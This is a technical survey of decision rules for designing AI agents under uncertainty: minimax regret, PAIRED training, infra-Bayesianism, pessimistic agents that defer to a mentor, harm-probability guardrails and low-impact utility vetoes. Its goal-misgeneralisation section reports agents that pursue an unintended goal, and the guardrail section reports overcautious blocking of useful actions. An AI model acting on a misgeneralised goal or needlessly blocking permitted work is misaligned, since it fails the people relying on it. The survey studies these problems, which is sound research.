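The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding an irrelevant option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose the agent can't randomise and has only two actions, guessing A and taking a safe payment of 4. Guessing A has a largest regret of 4, in world B, and the safe payment has a largest regret of 6, in world A, so the agent guesses A. If the designer now lets the agent guess B as well, the best payoff in world B rises from 4 to 10. The largest regret of guessing A rises to 10 while that of the safe payment remains 6, so the agent switches to the safe payment, even though it doesn't choose the new option.

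Maximin and expected utility avoid this problem because they score each action only by its own payoffs. Under minimax regret, giving a robot one more ability can change how it chooses among the old ones. The new option does show that more was achievable in world B, but whether that is a good reason to stop guessing A depends on how likely world B is, which the rule doesn't use.

Regret also counts a missed gain the same as an equally large loss. Suppose a bold action pays 10 in a good world and −5 in a bad one, while a cautious action pays 2 in both. The largest regret is 8 for the cautious action and 7 for the bold one, so an agent that has to pick one picks the bold action, even though this may leave the designer worse off than having no agent. Marklund and colleagues argue more generally that a comparison with the best achievable result can't separate disappointing outcomes from catastrophic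 ones. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it.

### Impossible mazes and easy ones

Many agents learn by practising in a simulator, so someone has to choose the simulated worlds. In the method Dennis describes in the fourth chapter of his thesis, the designer supplies an environment with some features left open, and a program fills them in. He calls this unsupervised environment design. In his main test, the environment is a 13-by-13 grid, and the open features are the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls. The agent sees only a small patch of the grid at a time.

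The simplest program places everything at random. This method is called domain randomisation, and it amounts to a uniform prior over layouts. Randomly placed blocks rarely form corridors, so the agent gets little practice at navigating a real maze.

A worst-case designer might instead train an adversary, a second program that scores higher the worse the agent does. The adversary's best move is to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does, so it can't learn which actions are better. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured this effect in a similar game where a mouse looks for cheese. For most of the training mixtures they tried, about 80% of the mazes that a worst-case adversary kept for practice were unsolvable. At most about 18% of randomly generated mazes were unsolvable. The agents trained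 with the worst-case adversary performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

### PAIRED

Dennis and his co-authors proposed a remedy in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three programs together. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to use, and the antagonist is a second agent to compare it with. The adversary builds the mazes. Each round of training has four steps.

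1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and the walls, one object at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The protagonist learns to narrow this gap, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to widen it.

The adversary now gets no reward for an impossible maze, where both agents score zero, or for a maze that both solve equally well. It does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, especially easy ones. An agent that reaches the goal almost at once scores nearly 1, while one that needs all the available time scores 0.1, so the gap is widest when the antagonist finishes quickly. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones, so the difficulty rises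 without anyone planning it.

Dennis proves that the protagonist ends up with a minimax regret policy if the three programs reach a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist are jointly doing as well as they can, but training may never reach one. The accuracy of the regret estimate also depends on how good the antagonist is. If the protagonist and the antagonist both fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary is not rewarded for building more like it.

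### The experiments of 2020

Dennis and his co-authors compared PAIRED with random mazes and with a plain worst-case adversary. They trained five agents with each method from different random starting points, then gave each agent ten trials in several mazes it had never seen. Agents trained with all three methods did well in the simplest layouts. In the two hardest mazes, which a person had designed, the agents had the following success rates.

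| Test maze | PAIRED | Worst-case adversary | Random mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 trials per method, 18% is nine successes, and trials with the same trained agent are not independent. In both mazes, PAIRED also failed more often than it succeeded. The experiment is stronger evidence for the explanation of why the other two methods fail than for any claim that PAIRED produces reliable agents. During training, the shortest route to the goal kept getting longer only in PAIRED's mazes.

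In a second experiment, a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper had to move forward while an adversary twisted its joints. Dennis and his co-authors gradually raised the limit on the adversary's strength over the first 300 rounds, from a tenth of the robot's own to equal strength, and then removed it. The worst-case adversary made the task impossible and drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. The PAIRED robot also coped better when the researchers changed its mass and the friction of the ground.

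This second comparison puts the worst-case method at a disadvantage, because earlier researchers had made it work by carefully limiting the adversary. A well-chosen uncertainty set might have made maximin work here too. PAIRED's advantage is that the designer didn't have to find the right limit.

### When minimax regret is sure to succeed

Dennis also proves that minimax regret selects a successful policy when a task has a clear notion of success that accounts for most of the reward. His theorem makes three assumptions:

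- Every achievable reward counts as either a success or a failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group.
- Some policy succeeds in every world where success is possible.

The proof compares a policy that succeeds in every solvable world with one that fails in at least one of them. The first policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because it can lose at most the spread among successes in a solvable world and the spread among failures in an unsolvable one. The second policy's regret is at least the gap in any solvable world where it fails. A policy that minimises its largest regret must therefore succeed wherever success is possible.

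Maximin has no such guarantee. In one of Dennis's examples, maximin ranks a policy that scores 0 in both worlds above a policy that scores 100 in one world and −1 in the other, which is hopeless.

A prior can also fail. Suppose a steady policy scores 75 in each of five worlds, and 75 or more counts as success. Each of five risky policies scores 0 in a different world and 100 in the other four. Under any prior, the expected scores of the risky policies average 80, so at least one of them beats the steady policy. Maximising expected score therefore selects a policy that fails in some world, whatever the prior. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, because its largest regret is 25 and that of each risky policy is 100.

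This conclusion assumes that the agent can't randomise. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random averages 80 in every world, so its largest regret is only 20, but it fails one time in five. The theorem excludes such mixtures by requiring every achievable reward to be a clear success or a clear failure. If the steady policy scored 85, its regret would be 15, and it would be a better choice than even the mixtures. A designer who can't prevent the solver from randomising should therefore keep the rewards for different kinds of success close together.

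The assumption that one policy succeeds wherever success is possible is also strong, and it fails in odds chess. For any policy in a lost position, some legal opponent defends perfectly against it but would have blundered after a different first move. If the agent doesn't randomise, every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of a full point, and minimax regret is no more useful than maximin for choosing between them. Minimising regret solves the problem of worlds where every policy fails, but it doesn't help when different worlds call for different policies and the agent can't tell the worlds apart in time.

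### Regret that nobody can reduce

The same problem can stop an agent from learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), which Dennis co-wrote, gives the example of a corridor that ends in a junction. The goal is on the left or right, the agent can't tell which, and its reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The best it can do is turn at random, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1. The adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so their regret never exceeds 0.9.

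A policy that tosses a coin at the junctions therefore satisfies minimax regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all. An adversary that maximises regret also keeps building junctions, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and stops building mazes where the agent could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

They fix it by applying the rule repeatedly. After finding a minimax regret policy, they keep its behaviour for everything the agent might observe in the highest-regret worlds, then minimise the largest regret over the remaining worlds, and so on. They prove that each round preserves the original guarantee and never increases the largest regret in the remaining worlds. Maximin needed a similar addition in chess, where the agent had to look for the best guarantee from every position it reached.

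In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. In some problems it could see which lever was correct. In the others it couldn't, and the rewards and penalties were ten times larger. Ordinary regret-based training used almost entirely problems with hidden answers, where every agent is right about once in 64 pulls, and the resulting agent failed even when it could see the answer. The repeated method solved every problem in which the answer was visible.

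Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to expose the problem, and they say it has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that the usual training methods don't measure regret accurately.

### Estimating regret

Nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated world, so practical methods estimate regret. One common estimate replaces the best possible score with the highest score the agent has achieved in that world. Another averages how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions during an attempt, counting any shortfall as zero. *TRACED* (2025) describes both as proxies for regret.

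These estimates can be poor. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot that finds its way with a laser sensor. Neither reliably picked out the layouts the robot solved sometimes but not always. The estimate based on the highest past score tended to rise with the robot's success rate, so the robot was trained on layouts it had already mastered. The fault was in the estimates, because training on regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could compute it exactly.

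Rutherford and colleagues proposed scoring each layout by its "learnability" instead, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Agents trained on high-scoring layouts outperformed those trained with regret-based methods in four kinds of environment. They also tested how agents performed on the worst few per cent of 10,000 random solvable layouts, which is a more direct check of robustness than a handful of hand-designed mazes.

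Learnability lacks the guarantee that made regret attractive. If the agent always fails a solvable maze, that maze has zero learnability but the maximum possible regret. Learnability is therefore useful for deciding what to practise next, but a low score everywhere doesn't show that the agent is safe to deploy.

Later papers use both approaches. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose training environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the target and reports that a new way of estimating it improved every training method tested.

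*SPADE* (2026) adapts the idea to language models. One model designs a task and writes a hint of a few sentences, and regret is the difference between the solver's results with and without the hint. The hinted attempts replace PAIRED's antagonist. The designing model gets little reward for a task that is impossible even with the hint, just as PAIRED's adversary gets none for walling off the goal.

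### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can become skilled during training and still pursue a goal its designer never intended, if pursuing that goal also worked well in the training worlds. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the mouse game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to run to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to find the cheese.

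They prove that maximising the average score allows this mistake. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one training maze in a thousand, and training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always running to the corner lowers the average score by at most 0.001, so an agent that does this meets the standard. Exact optimisation would rule out that agent, because a policy that loses any score in a possible maze isn't optimal. The mistake comes from a prior that gives very little weight to the mazes that reveal it, together with imperfect optimisation, which Dennis's model leaves out.

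Minimax regret rules this agent out, since its regret is close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see the whole maze, any policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of the minimum also has an average score within 0.01 of the best possible, for every distribution over the listed mazes. The designer doesn't have to know which wrong goal the agent might learn.

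They tested this in three grid-world games and varied the share of telling cases from 0.001% to 10%. In the second game, the cheese was on a dish, which the agent might mistake for the goal. In the third, the agent might collect keys for their own sake instead of using them to open chests. Agents trained on random worlds needed telling cases to make up about 10% of training in the first and third games and about 1% in the second. In the first game, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The best method, which made edited copies of high-regret worlds and used the exact regret, worked in all three games at every share tested.

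In the dish game, when telling cases were very rare, random training did worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The way regret was estimated also mattered in the game with keys and chests. The same editing method did worse than random training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the most informative cases, so the method underestimated the agent's regret in them.

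The guarantee also assumes that the adversary can produce the cases that reveal the agent's failures and that the reward is correct in them. When no training maze had the cheese outside the corner, the method still worked if its edits could move the cheese, but a method that only replays earlier mazes could never have found a maze with the cheese elsewhere. An error in the reward would be harder to catch, because designers are least likely to have checked the reward in rare cases. The adversary would then select those cases and train the agent to maximise the incorrect reward.

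## Between one prior and the worst case

Maximin and minimax regret both ignore how likely each world is. Most designers know something about the probabilities, even if they can't state them exactly, and several rules between the Bayesian and worst-case specifications let them express that partial knowledge. For each rule, the designer has to specify something extra, such as a set of priors or how much to trust a single prior, expressed as a number.

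### A set of priors

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described a decision-maker who holds a set $C$ of priors and judges each policy by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. It has the same formula as a worst-case specification, but the uncertainty set now represents a belief. They derived the formula from axioms about preferences, which depart from expected utility theory mainly by allowing that a person may prefer a mixture of two equally good options to either one alone. In the three-action table, if $C$ contains every prior, guessing A and guessing B each guarantee 0, but tossing a coin between them guarantees 5. Someone with a single prior would never rank the coin above both guesses.

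If $C$ contains one prior, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, and if $C$ contains every distribution, the agent follows pure maximin. For a case between these extremes, suppose the designer knows only that world A has a probability of at least 0.7. Guessing A then guarantees an expected payoff of 7, so the agent takes the safe payment. The designer doesn't have to specify an upper bound on the probability of A.

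A set of priors can also leave open how the unknowns depend on each other. For the three backup pumps that each fail in 1% of storms, the designer can specify only those three probabilities and let $C$ contain every joint distribution that fits them. If the worst outcome is a triple failure, the worst distribution in $C$ gives it a 1% chance, which is correct when the pumps share a power line. If the pumps fail independently, the agent prepares as if a triple failure were ten thousand times more likely than it is.

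### The contamination rule

A designer who has one reasonable prior $p_0$ but doesn't fully trust it can score each policy by

$$(1-e)\sum_\theta p_0(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta)+e\,\min_\theta U(\pi,\theta).$$

The weight on the worst case is $e$. The rule is Bayesian at $e=0$ and maximin at $e=1$. This contamination rule is the special case of maxmin expected utility in which $C$ contains every mixture that gives weight $1-e$ to $p_0$ and weight $e$ to some other distribution.

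Suppose the designer of the three-action agent assigns world A a prior probability of 0.9. Guessing A scores $9(1-e)$, because its worst payoff is 0, while the safe payment always scores 8. The agent therefore guesses A if $e$ is below 1/9 and takes the safe payment if $e$ is above 1/9. Equivalently, the lowest probability of A in the set is $0.9(1-e)$, which equals the old threshold of 0.8 when $e$ is 1/9.

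With only these three actions, the rule always agrees with one of the two pure specifications. It can do better than both if a compromise action is available, such as the "cautious lean", which scores 8.5 in world A and 7 in world B.

| Weight $e$ on the worst case | Guess A | Cautious lean | Safe payment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 9 | 8.35 | 8 | Guess A |
| 0.05 | 8.55 | 8.28 | 8 | Guess A |
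| 0.2 | 7.2 | 8.08 | 8 | Lean |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.68 | 8 | Safe |
| 1 (maximin) | 0 | 7 | 8 | Safe |

If the true probability of A is 0.75, the lean earns about 8.1 on average, the safe payment earns 8, and the guess earns 7.5. A designer who set $e=0.2$ therefore has no specification error, while using the unadjusted prior loses about 0.6 and using maximin loses about 0.1.

The restricted Nash response in poker is the same rule, with the opponent model as the prior and $e$ equal to $1-c$. There, $e$ is easy to interpret as the chance that the opponent departs from the model. Elsewhere, a sensible value depends heavily on the payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier for Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, the agent flies only if $e$ is below about one in 100,000, so it would refuse to fly if a designer had settled on $e=0.01$ after trying that value on the three-action table.

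The designer has to write a prior, a list of worlds and $e$, which is more than either pure specification requires. This is worthwhile only if the prior should get most of the weight. If every available prior is badly wrong, which is Dennis's first condition, the best $e$ may be close to 1.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of a problem with many steps, in which the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer writes a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of distributions over the next state for each state $s$ and action $a$. The solver then works out the value of each state from

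$$v(s)=\max_a\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. This resembles minimax search, with the choice of a distribution in place of the opponent's move. If every set contains one distribution, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and if every set contains all distributions, only the immediate rewards and the worst reachable states matter.

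The formula is easy to solve because it takes the worst case separately for every state and action. This can make the agent too pessimistic. In Grand-Clément's two-action problem, choosing by coin toss guaranteed success half the time because the two actions' chances of success summed to 1. If the worst case is taken separately for each action, both may always fail, and the guarantee falls to 0.

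Appel and Kosoy (2025) note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most research on learning in these problems also assumes that each set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains on the central distributions before deployment. These assumptions suit a robot that practises in an accurate simulator, but not an agent that must learn from the world itself.

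### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents of that kind. Kosoy described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for non-realizability, meaning that none of the agent's hypotheses is true. They regard this as the normal case, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no hypothesis the agent can compute describes all of it.

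Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the difficulty with a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. A Bayesian who assumes the sequence comes from a coin with a fixed, unknown bias never settles on a good prediction. At the end of each long run, this agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that does not appear at all in the next run.

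Appel and Kosoy's remedy, which they posted in 2020 as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, is to let each hypothesis be a set of distributions. A hypothesis can then state one property of the world and leave everything else open. "Every other bit is 0", for example, corresponds to the set of all distributions over sequences with that property. The agent can give ordinary prior weights $w_i$ to several such sets $\Psi_i$, and it values a policy at

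$$\sum_i w_i\min_{p\in\Psi_i}\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

This is a Bayesian specification if every set has one member, and maximin if there is only one set and it contains every distribution. The contamination rule uses two sets, one containing only $p_0$ and the other containing every distribution.

Gelb's main argument for sets is a betting game. Each of two yes-or-no questions is equally likely to have either answer. An opponent asks one, and the agent can decline or bet on the answer, winning 1.10 if right and losing 1 if wrong. A Bayesian whose prior treats the choice of question as independent of its own planned answers expects to gain 0.05, so it bets. But an opponent who knows the truth and can predict the agent's answers will ask a question the agent gets wrong whenever there is one, which is three-quarters of the time. The agent then loses 0.475 per round on average.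 An agent whose set covers every way the opponent might choose the question declines to bet.

A Bayesian could also decline if it believed that the opponent predicts its answers. That belief is true in this game, though Gelb considers it an odd causal assumption. The real difficulty is that the question depends on the agent's own policy, which leads to the problem Dennis raises about self-referential claims.

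Appel and Kosoy (2025) show how such an agent can learn which sets to rely on. They call a model true if the environment always behaves as the model allows, so several models can be true at once. They measure regret against the guaranteed value of a true model. An agent with low regret on every model eventually receives, on average, about as much reward as the highest guaranteed value among the true models. Their method for estimating the environment works like a prediction market, with one bettor for each model plus a pessimistic bettor who profits when the market overestimates rewards.

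For robust Markov decision processes, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on total regret over $T$ episodes that grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, whereas the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Cutting the average regret per episode tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$.

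### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for small problems without changing states. In their most informative test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that paid 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent kept an ordinary prior over which arm was better but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky.

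| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best at the time. With an accurate prior, a Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and had a much lower median regret in safe ones. The median doesn't reflect rare catastrophes, but a 1,000-point catastrophe in 1.5% of runs adds only about 15 points to the average loss, so the Bayesian agent still does better on average.

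The prior that failed was wrong by 98 percentage points, but a prior could have been far from accurate and still worked. The reported regrets imply that each pull of a trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding a good arm in a safe world adds 0.4. Once the agent knows which arm gives more reward, it should therefore avoid that arm whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. A designer who had set that probability at 10% would have got a cautious agent without any new theory. The experiment supports the use of sets only for designers who might assign a serious danger a probability below such a threshold, as people sometimes do.

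### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

So far the designer has had to specify the set. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the evidence determine it. They object that robust methods usually need roughly correct transition probabilities for every state, which an agent can learn only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

Their agent starts with a prior over a countable list of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models by their current probability and selects the most probable ones until their total exceeds $\beta$. It then finds the policy with the highest minimum expected reward over those models. Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. With $\beta=0.9$ the agent considers the first three models, and with $\beta=0.96$ it considers four. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the set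 grows towards the full list and the agent approaches pure maximin. With a very small $\beta$, the agent plans using only the most probable model, whereas a Bayesian would average over all of them.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it can defer a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring falls towards zero.

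Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be any event that a program within the computing limits of the model class can detect. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a doctored copy of the truth in which everything is the same until $E$ happens and all rewards are zero afterwards, and $c_E$ is the copy's prior weight relative to the truth. Until $E$ happens, no observation can tell the two apart, so the copy stays plausible for as long as the truth does. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy is in the agent's set, and any action that causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

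The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, so there is much less to specify. But the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a thousand and $c_E$ is also one in a thousand, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Watching the mentor first can raise the weight of the truth and make a lower $\beta$ sufficient. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid an equally simple unprecedented success. The agent can still improve on its mentor in ordinary ways. When the mentor chose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½ by tossing a coin, the agent learned to take the larger reward more often.

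All of this assumes that the true world-model is on the list. Cohen and Hutter point out that a list of every computable world-model would make the assumption harmless, but nobody could run an agent that used it. A list short enough to compute with would almost certainly leave out the true model, and this problem led Appel and Kosoy to use sets as hypotheses.

### Putting a ceiling on the chance of harm

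A designer can also apply the worst case only to safety and let another system pursue the reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks a planned action if its estimated probability of causing harm is too high. Averaging over theories can understate the danger when the correct theory is in the minority, so they look for the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible.

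The plausibility rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and give an action a 0.1%, 5% and 90% chance of harm, respectively. The probability-weighted average chance of harm is about 2.3%. With $\alpha=0.05$, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and uses the higher of their two harm probabilities, so its estimate is 5%. With $\alpha=0.01$, it keeps all three and its estimate rises to 90%.

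They prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the reported figure is at least the true chance of harm at all times and for all actions. As with the pessimistic agent, the prior must give the true theory some weight.

In their test, an agent chose among ten arms whose rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits, and too high a reward made the machine explode. With a low $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions but little reward, while a high $\alpha$ led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. There were 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at first, so the theorem gives a 90% guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0001, where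 the guardrail was too cautious to be of much use.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities and the danger that an agent will find errors in the estimate. Their later "Scientist AI" proposal averages over theories instead of taking the maximum. This is less cautious, but it prevents one far-fetched theory from blocking a useful action.

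### Changing the plan after learning something

Bayesians object that an agent with a set of priors can make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent should clearly say "tails" after tails, so it only has to decide what to say after heads.

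| Plan if the coin lands heads | First environment | Second environment | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, an agent that doesn't randomise prefers to say "tails". Once the coin has landed heads, each answer scores 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the worst case is 0 for both and the agent no longer prefers "tails".

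Infra-Bayesianism repairs this by having the agent remember the expected reward from the branch that didn't occur, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts back restores the guarantees after heads to 0.25 and 0.5. A Bayesian may find it strange to base a choice on rewards the agent would have received if the toss had come out differently. An agent with one prior doesn't need to consider them, because the missing branch adds the same amount to every option.

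Learning can also make a set of beliefs wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an unrelated event may have any probability from 0 to 1. The agent can take 4 or a bet that pays 10 on heads, and it chooses the bet because its expected value is 5. Before seeing the coin, it learns whether the two outcomes match, meaning that the coin landed heads and the event happened, or neither did. If they match, the probability of heads equals the event's unknown probability, and if they don't, the probability of tails does. Either way, heads could now have any probability from 0 to 1, so the bet's worst-case expected value falls to 0 and the agent takes the 4. It would have paid up to 1 not to be told. With a single prior, free information never lowers expected utility.

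Defenders of sets can reply that an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, as in Dennis's formulation, keeps the bet, because "bet whatever I hear" is worth 5 under every prior in the set. The infra-Bayesian update rule gives the same result for an agent that replans as it goes. Defenders can also say that the wider belief accurately reflects what the agent has learned, since the coin is tied to something it knows nothing about, but this reply is weaker because it doesn't justify the loss of 1.

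### Whether the extra machinery pays

Another Bayesian complaint is that sets of priors add complexity without a clear gain. By the minimax theorem, the policy that maxmin expected utility selects in a finite problem is also a best response to some prior, which belongs to the set if the set is convex and closed. In the example with the cautious lean, the agent with $e=0.2$ behaves exactly like a Bayesian who gives world A a probability of 0.72, so the designer could have specified 0.72 directly. But the designer would have had to know which direction was dangerous. If the tempting guess had been in world B, the right figure would have been 0.92, at the other end of the set.

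There is also no agreement on how to choose an action using a set of priors. Kyburg (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, reports that the leading candidate at the time of writing was Isaac Levi's rule, which permits any action that is best under at least one prior in the set. If the probability of A lies between 0.7 and 0.9, Levi's rule permits either guessing A or taking the safe payment, while maxmin expected utility requires the safe payment. This lack of agreement is a serious problem for a theory of rational belief. A designer has an easier task, because they can compare the rules by specification error. A set of priors is worth its extra complexity when the resulting policy earns more than the best policy the designer could have obtained by writing a single prior with the same effort.

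## When human values or the AI's own aims are the unknown

In most of the examples so far, the designer knew what counted as a good outcome and was unsure about the world. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, the designer is often unsure how to write down people's values or what goal a system has acquired in training. The designer can put either unknown into an uncertainty set, just like an opponent's moves.

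### A veto for every candidate utility function

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a way to stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal is simple or dangerous. One way to limit impact is to treat the utility function itself as the unknown. The designer writes a set $\mathcal V$ of candidate utility functions and shifts each one so that shutting down immediately has an expected utility of 0. The agent then looks for

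$$\max_\pi\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[v(X)\mid O,\pi\big],$$

where $X$ is the outcome and $O$ contains the facts about the world that the designer has programmed in. Shutting down guarantees 0, so the agent never chooses a policy that it expects to leave any candidate worse off than shutting down would. Each candidate has a veto.

Suppose a household robot has two guesses about what its owner wants.

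| | Owner wants a tidy room | Owner wants papers left alone | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the desk | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| Clean the floor | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the worst-case specification, the robot cleans the floor. If nine in ten owners want a tidy room, tidying the desk is worth 4.2 on average and cleaning the floor 1.9, so the worst-case specification loses 2.3 on average. The designer may accept this loss to ensure that the robot never moves the wrong papers.

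Adding candidates can lower the guarantee but never raise it. If the set contains both a utility function $v$ and its opposite $-v$, any policy that raises the expected value of one lowers the other by the same amount. No policy can then guarantee more than 0, and the robot may do nothing, which raises the error to 4.2. The same can happen with candidates that aren't exact opposites. If each of three candidates counts only one heir's share of a fixed inheritance, no division gives all three heirs more than they would otherwise have had.

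Utility functions have no natural scale, and setting shutdown to 0 fixes only their zero points, so the worst case also depends on the choice of units. Suppose an agent has ten hours to work, and each hour raises either one candidate by 1 or another by 0.1. To maximize the smaller gain, it spends about 9.1 hours on the second candidate. That candidate may rise more slowly because it is harder to satisfy, or only because the designer wrote it in larger units. If it is also the wrong candidate, most of the agent's work is wasted.

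A Bayesian who averages over candidate utility functions also needs to put them on a common scale. The veto works without one, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. So a designer who can't compare the strength of different people's preferences can still use the rule to exclude harmful policies, but not to choose among the helpful ones.

### Learning which candidate is right

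An agent can follow maximin and still learn about values. Suppose it has two candidates for the correct values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and can choose among three outcomes. The first outcome is worth 5 under $v_1$ and 0 under $v_2$, the second is worth 0 under $v_1$ and 5 under $v_2$, and the third is a compromise worth 3 under both. Before choosing, the agent gets a signal that points to the correct candidate 75% of the time.

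Always choosing the compromise guarantees 3. Following the signal earns 5 in three-quarters of cases, whichever candidate is correct, so it guarantees an average of 3.75. The agent therefore follows the signal, and no one has to specify a prior over the candidates. It would do the same with any signal that was right more than 60% of the time.

The example doesn't show that a prior would have been hard to write, because a Bayesian agent follows the same policy under any prior that gives $v_1$ a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The designer also had to state how often the signal is right under each candidate. That is a belief about how people reveal their values, and it may be harder to write than the prior.

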